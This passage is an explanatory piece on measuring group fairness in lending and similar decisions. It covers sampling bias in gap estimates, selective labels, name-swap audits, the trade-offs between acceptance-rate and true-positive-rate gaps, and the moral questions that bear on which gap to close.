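With more than two groups, each pair has its own gap. Fairlearn's functions subtract the lowest group rate from the highest. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) also uses the largest difference between any two groups, on the Rawlsian ground that a system should be judged by how it treats the worst-off group.

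The largest gap grows with the number of groups, even when every group has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose each of the 2,000 loan applicants had a 47.5% chance. With two groups of 1,000, the higher acceptance rate would exceed the lower by about 0.02 on average, purely by chance. With 20 groups of 100, the highest would exceed the lowest by about 0.19. Someone who compared the two results might wrongly conclude that the lender discriminates more by, say, region than by sex.

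In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found this upward bias in every summary they examined, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance between groups. The variance is the easiest to correct, because its expected value is the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error. An auditor can estimate that average and subtract it.

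An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 5,000 people divided into 100 equal groups for which a model performed equally well. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the sampling noise once did not help, but subtracting both layers raised the share of intervals containing zero to 99.7%. For a real model that predicts income from census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true-positive rates by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included zero.

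The tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* gives a real example of an unstable largest gap. It counts COMPAS defendants as "selected" when their risk score is 5 or higher, so selection is unfavorable here. The selection rate is 73% for Native Americans and 20% for defendants recorded as "Other", which gives a largest gap of 0.52, with a bootstrap interval from 0.38 to 0.82. But the data include only 11 Native Americans, eight of whom were selected. The interval is very wide and, given what Lum and colleagues found, probably too high as well.

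Ignoring small groups can hide serious disparities, though it would be easier. Suppose a lender accepts 80% each of Black men and White women, and 20% each of Black women and White men. If the four groups are the same size, the acceptance rate is 50% for each sex and each race. Grazioso and colleagues describe an approach by Kearns and colleagues that checks such combinations but multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 0.45 for a group with 1% of the applicants then counts as 0.0045. This weighting keeps tiny groups from dominating the result, but Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that it may give those groups little protection.

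Merging groups is another way to gain precision, but as the COMPAS tutorial points out, combining Asian and Native American defendants makes sense only if they face similar kinds of discrimination. Testing each of 20 groups at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average. A reasonable compromise is to choose the most important comparisons in advance, report every group's rate with its count and interval, and treat the largest gap as a reason to collect more data.

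### Outcomes the lender never sees

All of this assumes that the auditor knows who is qualified, which a lender's records show only for the people it accepted. For group 2, the records contain 250 acceptances, 180 repayments and 750 refusals. That is enough for the acceptance rate, but the true-positive rate is

180/(180 + m)

where m is the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. In the example m is 120, but the lender's records are consistent with any number from 0 to 750, and so with any TPR from 0.19 to 1. For group 1, the possible range is 0.64 to 1. The TPR gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.81, and the lender can't even tell which group it favours. The standard error of 0.031 is negligible next to this.

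Measuring the true-positive-rate gap using only accepted applicants always gives 0, whatever the true gap is, because everyone in the comparison was accepted and both true-positive rates are therefore 1. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes this in a proof that zero disparity among accepted people doesn't guarantee zero disparity overall. Yet *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) reports that training and evaluating models on accepted people alone is common enough in credit scoring to have a name, the "known good-bad" approach.

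Lenders can also predict the missing outcomes with a model, which is called reject inference. Suppose the model is right about group 1 but predicts that 8% of the refused applicants in group 2 would have repaid, when the true figure is 16%. The estimate then includes 60 wrongly refused people instead of 120. Group 2's estimated TPR is 180/240 = 0.75, and the TPR gap appears to be 0.15 instead of 0.30. Valdrighi and colleagues give a general formula for this distortion, which grows with both the group's refusal rate and the prediction error. They also warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the estimated gap may do so by exploiting the errors, without changing the real gap.

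The cleanest remedy is to accept some applicants at random. If the lender gave loans to 100 randomly chosen people from the 750 refused in group 2, about 16 would repay and 84 would default. Allowing for sampling error, these outcomes would narrow the range for group 2's TPR from 0.19–1 to roughly 0.51–0.73. The defaults would hurt the borrowers as well as the lender.

A few lenders have accepted some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 applicants accepted normally, 39% went at least three months without paying. Among 1,967 accepted at random, 66% did. Kozodoi and colleagues treat the random sample as representative of everyone who applies, but the numbers don't quite fit. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants in the file had failed to pay, the overall rate would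 be only 58%. Either the random sample came from a riskier mix of applicants or the file leaves out many refusals. Random acceptance corrects sampling bias only for the pool of applicants it draws from.

A follow-up sample is cheaper. The lender could trace some of the people it refused and check whether they repaid a loan from another lender. It would have to assume that they would have behaved the same way with its own loan, which might have had a different size and interest rate. This method also provides no repayment data on people whom every lender refused, who are probably the worst risks.

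Sometimes an organization's ordinary procedures already create the randomization needed. From 2008 to 2013, New York City courts assigned judges to bail hearings more or less at random, and some judges released 85% or more of defendants. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) measures how misconduct among released defendants changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extrapolates to estimate what it would be if a judge released everyone. An earlier paper by the same team, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), found that an algorithm would recommend releasing White defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference was 77% of the total racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations.

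The method assumes that assignment is close to random, that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, and that the extrapolation has the right shape. The last assumption is much riskier for a selective lender. Suppose one loan officer accepts everyone in group 2 with a score of at least 0.5, and another accepts everyone with at least 0.3. The first accepts 25% of applicants, of whom 72% repay, and the second accepts 40%, of whom 60% repay. A straight line through these two points implies that 12% would repay if everyone got a loan. The true figure is 30%, and 12% is impossible because the applicants who repay the first officer already make up 18% of the group. The New York judges came much closer to releasing everyone, so their data required less extrapolation.

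Statisticians can also adjust for the missing outcomes by giving more weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones. This requires that accepted and refused people with the same recorded characteristics be equally likely to repay, and that everyone have some chance of acceptance (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*). The second condition is "rarely reasonable" when people make the decisions, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because some cases are so clear that every decision-maker decides them the same way. The single-threshold rule violates this condition completely, since nobody with a score of 0.4 or 0.1 gets a loan and there are therefore no borrowers with those scores to weight more heavily.

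The Monedo data also give reason for caution about reweighting. Kozodoi and colleagues tested several ways of estimating how well a credit model ranks applicants, then compared the estimates with the model's performance on the random sample. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, the typical error was 0.123 when they ignored refused applicants and 0.128 when they used reweighting. It fell to 0.011 when they included the refused applicants and repeatedly drew plausible outcomes for them from earlier risk estimates. This is a large improvement, but a method that estimates overall accuracy well could still be wrong about one group.

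An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report bounds, such as the range of 0.19 to 1 for group 2's TPR. Mild assumptions narrow the bounds a little. If applicants with lower scores are no more likely to repay than those who score 0.6, at most 60% of the 750 refused people would have repaid, and group 2's TPR must be at least 0.29. The same reasoning gives at least 0.75 for group 1. The TPR gap could still be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.71.

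Bounds can still support some firm conclusions. Liu and colleagues measure fairness by acceptance rates and accuracy by the share of correct decisions, and make no assumptions about how outcomes came to be missing. When the data show that a decision rule cannot be among the best available, their method constructs another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could use this result without knowing who would have repaid.

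### Wrong outcomes and missing group labels

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Suppose an employer's files list 300 people in one group as qualified, and it accepted 240 of them, for a measured TPR of 0.80. Another 100 qualified people in the group were recorded as unqualified, and the employer accepted 10 of them. The true TPR is (240 + 10)/(300 + 100) = 0.625. If another group has accurate records and a TPR of 0.80, the measured gap is zero and the true gap is 0.175. These errors don't affect the acceptance-rate gap, since it doesn't use records of who was qualified.

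The errors distort the measured TPR because they are correlated with the employer's decisions. If the employer had accepted 80 of the 100 misrecorded people, the true TPR would still be 0.80. A correlation is likely in practice, because a model trained on the faulty records will learn to give low scores to people like those 100. More data of the same kind will not reveal the problem, so the auditor has to recheck a random sample of the records, including people listed as unqualified.

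Group membership may be missing too, and many auditors then infer it from information such as surnames and addresses. Suppose this inference puts 10% of each group in the loan example into the other group, and the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The measured acceptance rates become 0.655 and 0.295, and the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.36. If the mistakes are related to the decisions, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

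Leaving out people whose group is unknown can also distort the result. *Fairness Theatre* instead reports the 42 people of unknown gender in its test data as a separate category. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that auditors need a baseline for judging the effect of missing labels. In one of its cases, hiding labels changed the audit's recommendation less often than rerunning the audit did.

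### Changing only the name

Some of these problems disappear if the auditor creates the applications. In a name-swap audit, she submits versions of each application that differ only in the name, which suggests a member of group 1 or group 2. Both groups then have identical qualifications, so unequal base rates cannot cause an acceptance-rate gap. The auditor also doesn't need to know who would have succeeded.

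The pairing also makes the estimate more precise. A hypothetical audit of a language model that screens job applicants submits 1,000 applications, each under two names, one for each group. The model accepts both versions of 240 applications, rejects both versions of 700, accepts only the group 1 version of 40, and accepts only the group 2 version of 20. The acceptance rates are 0.28 and 0.26, and the gap is 0.02. Because 940 pairs received the same decision under both names, the standard error is √(60 − 20²/1,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.008, and the 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.035. If the two groups had submitted 1,000 different applications each, the standard error would be 0.020 and the interval would include zero.

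Some of the 60 changed decisions may not be due to the names. A language model may give different answers to the same application on different runs, so the auditor should submit exact copies too and see how often the decision changes. She should also use many names for each group, because the two names in a single pair could differ in the age or social class they suggest, and the result would apply only to that pair.

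A name-swap audit measures the response to a name, which is narrower than discrimination in general. Arnold and colleagues examined a conventional bail algorithm in 2024 that used 12 facts about each defendant, such as earlier convictions, but not name or race. A name-swap audit would have found a gap of zero. Yet the algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher, on average, than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, because nearly all of the 12 facts differed between the two groups in a way that raised Black defendants' scores.

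## How unequal base rates link the two gaps

A name-swap audit gives both groups the same base rate, but real groups of applicants rarely have equal base rates. In the loan example, the rates are 0.60 and 0.30. When base rates differ like this, a lender can rarely change one gap without changing the other.

### Splitting the acceptance-rate gap

Some of the people a lender accepts are qualified and some are not. Qualified people make up a share π of the group, and the lender accepts a fraction TPR of them. Unqualified people make up the remaining 1 − π, and the lender accepts a fraction FPR of them. Therefore

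acceptance rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Under the single-threshold rule, the acceptance rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70 for group 1 and 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25 for group 2.

To see where the gap of 0.45 comes from, imagine that the lender treated group 1 exactly as it treats group 2, accepting 60% of its qualified members and 10% of its unqualified ones. Group 1's acceptance rate would be π₁·TPR₂ + (1 − π₁)·FPR₂ = 0.40. Adding and subtracting this imaginary rate splits the gap into three parts, as Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, show:

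acceptance-rate gap = π₁(TPR₁ − TPR₂) + (1 − π₁)(FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (π₁ − π₂)(TPR₂ − FPR₂)

For the single-threshold rule, the parts are

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.45

The 0.18 comes from the TPR gap and the 0.12 from the FPR gap. The 0.15 would remain even if the lender closed both gaps by applying group 2's current TPR and FPR to everyone.

The formula divides the gap arithmetically and does not identify its causes. Base rates account for 0.15 in this calculation, but the remaining 0.30 cannot all be attributed to the lender, because the TPR and FPR gaps also come from how scores are spread out in the two groups.

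The split also depends on which group's rates are used. Using group 1's rates instead gives 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.15. The base-rate part, 0.15, is unchanged here only because TPR − FPR is 0.50 in both groups. With a threshold of 0.7, the total is again 0.45, but the base-rate part is 0.11 using group 2's rates and 0.15 using group 1's. An auditor who publishes the split should say which group's rates it uses.

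### A classifier that makes no mistakes

Suppose the lender could predict repayment perfectly and accepted exactly those who would repay. Both true-positive rates would be 1 and both false-positive rates 0, so the TPR gap would be zero. But the lender would accept 600 people in group 1 and 300 in group 2, an acceptance-rate gap of 0.30. Any other acceptance-rate gap, including zero, means the lender has made mistakes.

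A similar result holds for imperfect classifiers that satisfy equalized odds (equal TPRs and equal FPRs). The first two parts of the split are then zero. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, derive what is left:

acceptance-rate gap = (π₁ − π₂)(TPR − FPR)

Since TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, the acceptance-rate gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same limit by training a model to re-encode people's data so that the two groups look alike among the qualified, and also among the unqualified. If the encoding succeeds completely, every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds, and none has a larger acceptance-rate gap than the perfect classifier.

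The single-threshold rule's acceptance-rate gap of 0.45 exceeds the limit of 0.30, so an auditor who knows only the acceptance rates and base rates can tell that the rule violates equalized odds. A gap below 0.30 would not show that the rule satisfies equalized odds.

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as achieving equalized odds without affecting demographic parity. This is true if the baseline is the gap in the outcomes themselves. But a lender that now accepts equal shares of both groups would create a gap in acceptance rates by switching to an equalized-odds rule, unless the new rule had no power to predict repayment.

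### What is impossible

If base rates differ between groups, a classifier can equalize acceptance rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates all at once only if its decisions carry no information about who is qualified.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Equalized odds holds, so the acceptance-rate gap is (π₁ − π₂)(TPR − FPR).
2. Acceptance rates are equal, so this product is zero.
3. Base rates differ, so π₁ − π₂ is not zero. Therefore TPR = FPR.

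When TPR equals FPR, a qualified applicant is no more likely to get a loan than an unqualified one. For example, a lottery that accepts 40% of each group gives loans, on average, to 240 qualified and 160 unqualified people in group 1, and to 120 qualified and 280 unqualified people in group 2. The acceptance rate, TPR and FPR are all 0.40 in both groups, and the borrowers are no more likely to repay than the applicants as a whole. Accepting everyone, refusing everyone, or using any rule based on something unrelated to repayment also makes TPR equal FPR.

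*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the proof from decisions to scores. Suppose the two groups' score distributions match overall, among qualified people, and among unqualified people. If base rates differ, the score must be statistically independent of the outcome. The proof applies the same subtraction to whole distributions instead of rates.

Two better-known impossibility results concern calibration rather than acceptance rates. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS had unequal false-positive rates for Black and White defendants, and its developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that when a score is calibrated within each group, the groups can have equal average scores among qualified people and also among unqualified people only if base rates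 are equal or prediction is perfect. In the loan example, whose scores are calibrated, qualified applicants average 0.73 in group 1 and 0.54 in group 2. Chouldechova similarly proved that, for yes-or-no decisions with unequal base rates, equalized odds is incompatible with equal precision unless the classifier makes no false positives or no true positives.

Equal acceptance rates can coexist with a calibrated score and a single threshold. Garg and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 people, of whom 56 and 51 are qualified. In one group, 20 people score 0.5 and 40 score 0.75, while in the other, 40 score 0.5 and 20 score 0.75. Everyone else scores below 0.5. A threshold just below 0.5 accepts 60 people from each group, but this equality is a coincidence of where the threshold falls. A threshold of 0.55 would accept 40 and 20.

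Equal acceptance rates are also compatible with equal precision, but when base rates differ, this combination creates a TPR gap. Both groups must have the same number of successful loans per applicant, so in the loan example group 1's TPR would have to be half of group 2's.

### Closing both gaps at once

The impossibility result requires equal false-positive rates. Without that condition, a lender can bring both the acceptance-rate gap and the TPR gap to zero and still make useful decisions. Setting the two acceptance rates equal, with a common TPR, and solving for FPR₂ gives

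FPR₂ − FPR₁ = (π₁ − π₂)(TPR − FPR₁)/(1 − π₂)

The right-hand side is positive for any classifier that does better than chance in group 1. A smaller share of the group with the lower base rate is qualified, so at the same TPR that group supplies fewer qualified borrowers, and the lender must accept more unqualified ones to match the other group's acceptance rate. If the lender keeps the single-threshold rule for group 1, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40, group 2's FPR must be 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.50/0.70 = 0.61.

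Whether a lender can reach those rates by choosing thresholds depends on each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows every combination of TPR and FPR that a score can produce as the threshold moves. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR, and a useful score has a curve above it.

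If both groups have the same ROC curve and the curve rises all the way, each TPR goes with only one FPR. Two thresholds that give equal true-positive rates must therefore give equal false-positive rates as well. That is equalized odds, so acceptance rates cannot also be equal unless the decisions are useless. (One exception is a curve that reaches a TPR of 1 early and then runs flat. The lender could accept every qualified person in both groups while accepting different shares of the unqualified.)

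When both groups have the same ROC curve, equalizing acceptance rates opens a TPR gap in the other direction. If group 2 had group 1's ROC curve, a lender that accepted 70% of each group would have a TPR of 0.90 in group 1 and 0.97 in group 2. To accept the same share of a group with fewer qualified people, the lender has to accept lower scores, which lets in more of the qualified people along with many more of the unqualified.

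In the loan example as it stands, the groups have different curves, but the curves cross, and the lender can close both gaps at the crossing point. It keeps the threshold of 0.5 for group 1. In group 2, it accepts the 400 people who score 0.4 or more and a random half of the 600 who score 0.1. It then accepts 700 people from each group, including on average 270 of group 2's 300 qualified members, so both true-positive rates are 0.90. Apart from accepting everyone or no one, this is the only way to close both gaps by setting a threshold for each group and drawing lots among people exactly at the threshold.

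Group 2 now has 430 borrowers who default, compared with 70 under the single-threshold rule, but an auditor who checked only the two gaps would find nothing wrong.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) works through such combinations for an invented bank, where an algorithm selects mortgage applications for further review. One-third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with one-tenth of the 2,000 young workers. Each cell below gives the experienced workers' rate first.

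| What is equal | TPR | FPR | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rates | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| TPR and FPR | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.34 |
| TPR and acceptance rate | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| FPR and acceptance rate | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35 |

The first row is no better than a lottery. Each of the others equalizes two rates and gives up the third.

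Bargh and colleagues also show the proof graphically. For a fixed acceptance rate q, the identity π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR = q is a straight line on the ROC graph, with a slope of −(1 − π)/π. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which cross only on the diagonal, at the point where TPR and FPR both equal q. Above the diagonal, the horizontal distance between the lines is the difference in FPR that a lender must accept to equalize both acceptance rates and true-positive rates.

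Bargh and colleagues' practical concern is audits that have data on decisions but not outcomes. Such an audit may compare each group's share of accepted applicants with its share of all applicants, which they prove is equivalent to comparing acceptance rates. In the loan example, group 1 makes up half of all applicants and 74% of accepted applicants. Because matching shares are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal error rates, Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before drawing conclusions from acceptance rates. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in lending, because calculating base rates also requires the missing outcomes.

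### Small gaps instead of zero

No lender needs a gap of exactly zero, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small gaps are allowed. Smola and Smola prove a bound for classifiers that satisfy equalized odds exactly and have an acceptance-rate gap of size Δ. If p is the share of all applicants who are qualified, then

share of wrong decisions ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − Δ/|π₁ − π₂|)

The reasoning is short. Under equalized odds, TPR − FPR has size Δ/|π₁ − π₂|, so a small gap means that the lender barely distinguishes qualified from unqualified people, and it must then make many mistakes. In the loan example p is 0.45, and the bound gives these minimums:

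| Acceptance-rate gap | Fewest possible wrong decisions out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 0.03 | 810 |
| 0.10 | 600 |
| 0.15 | 450 |
| 0.30 | 0 |

Refusing everyone would produce 900 wrong decisions, so an equalized-odds rule with an acceptance-rate gap of 0.03 can reduce that number by at most 10%. The single-threshold rule makes 410 wrong decisions. An equalized-odds rule would need an acceptance-rate gap of at least 0.16 to match it.

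These minimums are optimistic. To reach 810 by lending only to 60 qualified people in group 1 and 30 in group 2, a lender would have to be certain that those 90 people would repay. The highest score in the example is 0.8, so this lender would do worse than 810.

A second bound allows small gaps in all three rates. In each group, Smola and Smola show, TPR − FPR is at most

(acceptance-rate gap + the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap)/|π₁ − π₂|

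where every gap counts as a positive number. This follows from rearranging the three-part split. If the lender allows gaps of 0.05 in everything, TPR − FPR can be no more than 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, compared with 0.50 under the single-threshold rule. Keeping it at 0.50 would require the two gaps in the formula to add up to at least 0.15.

The problem grows with the difference in base rates. In the COMPAS data that Smola and Smola use, reoffending rates for Black and White defendants differ by 0.13, and the bound permits a TPR − FPR of 0.50 if the two gaps add up to 0.07. In their data on high incomes among White and non-White Californians, base rates differ by 0.09, and the gaps need to add up to only 0.04 for the same TPR − FPR. An auditor might not detect gaps that small. The impossibility theorem holds in all these cases, but it is a much more serious obstacle in the loan example than in the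 Californian data.

Equal acceptance rates have a cost even when the lender ignores equalized odds. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under equal acceptance rates the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. False positives raise a group's acceptance rate above its base rate and false negatives lower it, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out in the acceptance rate, but they add up in the error rate. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. If both groups have acceptance rate a, the sum of the errors is at least

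|0.60 − a| + |0.30 − a| ≥ 0.30

and at least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more.

This applies even to a lender that knows who will repay. If it accepted 45% of each group, it would have to refuse 150 people in group 1 who would repay and accept 150 in group 2 who would default, for an error rate of 0.15 in each group. The bound is less informative for a lender with ordinary information. The single-threshold rule already has error rates of 0.22 and 0.19, which add up to 0.41, so the bound does not show that equal acceptance would increase the total error. The rule that closes both gaps has error rates of 0.22 and 0.46, which add up to 0.68, much more than the theorem requires.

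Zhao and Gordon also cover acceptance rates that are only roughly equal. The minimum sum of the error rates falls by the size of the gap in acceptance rates, so a gap of 0.10 lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size, which is useful when one is small. Suppose group 2 made up only 5% of applicants, and a lender with perfect information accepted 60% of each group. It would make no mistakes in group 1 and be wrong about 30% of group 2. Its overall error rate would be only 1.5%, which hides the fact that all the mistakes are in group 2.

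### Equal base rates are not enough

The acceptance-rate gap and the TPR gap can differ even when base rates are equal. The third part of the split is then zero, but the TPR gap and the FPR gap can still cancel each other out. Rivas and Frank prove that an acceptance-rate gap of zero is compatible with any TPR gap from −1 to 1, even when half of each group is qualified.

Suppose two groups each have 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, and a lender accepts 500 people from each group. In the most extreme case, it accepts all the qualified applicants in one group and only the unqualified applicants in the other. Both acceptance rates are 0.50, but the TPR gap is 1. No real lender would do this, but a milder version is plausible. If the lender examines group 1's files carefully, it might accept 450 qualified applicants there. If it chooses from group 2 at random and accepts 250 qualified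 applicants, the acceptance-rate gap is still zero and the TPR gap is 0.40.

If two groups have the same base rate π and the same false-positive rate, their acceptance-rate gap equals π times their TPR gap. An auditor can safely infer the direction of one gap from the other only when both conditions hold.

Closing the acceptance-rate gap can also reverse the TPR gap. According to Rivas and Frank, a TPR gap in favour of group 1 changes sign exactly when group 2's TPR rises, relative to group 1's, by more than the original gap. If the lender in the running example accepted the 600 best-scoring people in each group, breaking ties at random, group 1's TPR would fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and group 2's would rise from 0.60 to 0.87. Group 2's TPR would therefore rise by 0.37 relative to group 1's, which is more than the original gap of 0.30, so the gap would become −0.07. Rivas and Frank saw the same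 reversal when they trained models on census income data under increasingly strict limits on the acceptance-rate gap.

### Adding more criteria to the list

Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. An auditor might check acceptance rates, both error rates, and perhaps the same rates at several thresholds. But if the two groups' data differ at all, a classifier that satisfies every criterion on the list still violates some other criterion. Unlike the other impossibility results, this one does not depend on unequal base rates.

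A criterion here requires the average of some quantity to be the same in both groups, as with equal acceptance rates or equal true-positive rates. Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction, and the groups satisfy the criterion if the result is zero. If every criterion in a list gives zero, the vector must point in a direction that none of them measures. Since the groups differ, the vector is not zero, so a new criterion that measures along it will give a nonzero result.

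For example, two groups of applicants can have the same average income but different spreads. Even if an auditor also checks that the spreads match, the groups may still differ in other ways, such as how many people are very poor.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it defines fairness as the groups' data having identical distributions, which is far more than most people would ask of a lender. The criterion that fails may have no bearing on loans, and Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem also applies only to data that can take infinitely many values. The loan example has only four scores, so three comparisons (the shares of each group scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4) are enough to establish that the groups' scores have the same distribution.

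A longer list of criteria also helps. Smola and Smola measured how much of the difference between real groups a well-chosen list would not capture. On a standard squared measure of distance, two criteria left only about 10% of the difference between Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data uncaptured. For White and non-White Californians, it took 30 criteria to reach about the same level. But a single criterion built from the observed difference between those two groups of Californians left 4%.

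## Choosing which gap to close

When base rates differ, a lender can rarely bring both gaps to zero without lending to many people who will default. It has to close one gap or leave both open. The choice depends partly on facts about the records and partly on moral judgments, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Do the records measure what the decision should depend on, and are they equally reliable for both groups?
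2. Does the base-rate difference come from injustice, and is it this lender's responsibility to offset it?
3. Who has a claim to a loan: every applicant, or only those who would repay?
4. Are there enough loans for everyone who has a claim?

### What the records measure

Much of the disagreement over the two gaps starts with whether the recorded outcome matches what the decision-maker wants to predict. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, call the latter the "construct" and distinguish it from the recorded outcome. A judge who sets bail cares whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the files show only arrests. A university wants students who will succeed, but a model has to learn from something measurable, such as graduation within six years.

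Since the construct usually can't be observed, people have to make assumptions about it. Yeom and Tschantz compare two assumptions, or worldviews, from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the records are accurate. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the construct, so any difference between them in the records is an error.

In their account, a fairness test suits a worldview if it meets two conditions. Every classifier that passes must avoid "disparity amplification", an acceptance-rate gap larger than the true difference between the groups. A classifier that predicts the construct perfectly must also pass. If the groups are really equal, equal acceptance rates meet both conditions. If the records are accurate, equalized odds meets both, because it keeps the acceptance-rate gap from exceeding the difference in base rates.

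In the loan example, the true difference is 0.30 if the records are accurate and 0 if the groups are equal. The single-threshold rule has an acceptance-rate gap of 0.45, so it amplifies the disparity under either worldview. Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true and also define intermediate ones. If half of the recorded difference came from faulty records, for example, an acceptance-rate gap of up to 0.15 would not count as amplification.

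Assuming the wrong worldview can do harm. Suppose the groups are really equal but the records show base rates of 0.60 and 0.30. A classifier that reproduced the records exactly would satisfy equalized odds and still accept group 1 twice as often for no good reason. If instead the records are right and the lender equalizes acceptance rates, it must make at least as many errors as Zhao and Gordon's bound requires.

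This argument supports equalized odds, but not equal true-positive rates alone. If a lender accepted 80% of group 1 by lottery and the best-scoring 40% of group 2, both groups would have a TPR of 0.80, but their acceptance rates would differ by 0.40.

The reliability of recorded outcomes varies by field. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call errors in these records perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They consider lending a relatively easy case because failure to pay is exactly the event the lender wants to predict. Arrests are a less reliable measure of crime, especially for drug offences, because the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

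Errors in the information used to make predictions are less serious than errors in the recorded outcomes, which a model cannot correct for. Mitchell and colleagues mention immigrant communities whose members often borrowed and repaid informally, so their credit files understate how reliable they are. If the outcomes are accurate, a model that takes group membership into account can learn to correct for this.

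### Base rates that reflect injustice

Accurate records can still reflect unjust circumstances. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why groups with the same innate potential can have different records. Their abilities may be equal but look unequal because of "measurement bias", or "life's bias" may have made their abilities unequal, for instance when people from poorer families cannot afford unpaid internships.

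An example from the philosopher Reuben Binns illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. In the example, women have worse repayment records than men. This could be measurement bias, if lenders give men more time before recording a missed payment. It could also be life's bias, if women are more often single parents and therefore find it harder to repay.

The argument for treating the two alike is that a woman may not be responsible for the circumstances that make repayment difficult, just as she is not responsible for a lender's double standard. If it is unfair for the double standard to disadvantage her, it seems unfair for those circumstances to do so too.

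But theories of justice differ on which circumstances are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people are not responsible for. Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, provided social class does not influence them and the worst-off benefit. Others think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and leads to differences in measured ability. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about group 2's base rate and still disagree about whether it calls for correction.

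Hertweck and colleagues formulate and then reject the natural rule that acceptance rates should be equalized if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and the difference between them comes from measurement bias or unjust circumstances. They argue that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. One reason to agree is that a loan may leave someone worse off if injustice has made them unable to repay it, and a grant or easier terms might serve them better. A police force may also want officers from every community for reasons unrelated to how the candidates' test scores came about.

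A lender may not be responsible for correcting even a clear injustice. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites the economist H. Peyton Young's point that fair decisions by separate institutions do not automatically produce a fair society. A lender could use this as a reason to leave the problem to the government, but the disadvantage may then go uncorrected.

### Claims to a loan, and scarcity

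The third question determines whom to compare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing everyone when people prefer one decision whatever the outcome, as with release before trial or admission to college. Loans fit this description less well because a default harms the borrower, and this counts in favour of using the TPR gap for loans.

The argument changes when loans are scarce. Suppose the lender has money for only 450 loans but knows exactly which 900 applicants would repay. Equalizing true-positive rates would give 300 loans to group 1 and 150 to group 2, half of the qualified applicants in each. Equalizing acceptance rates would give 225 loans to each group, reaching 37.5% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 75% in group 2. Every borrower would repay in either case, so the usual objection that equal acceptance rates force a lender to accept unqualified people would not apply. The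 only dispute would be over which qualified applicants are denied loans.

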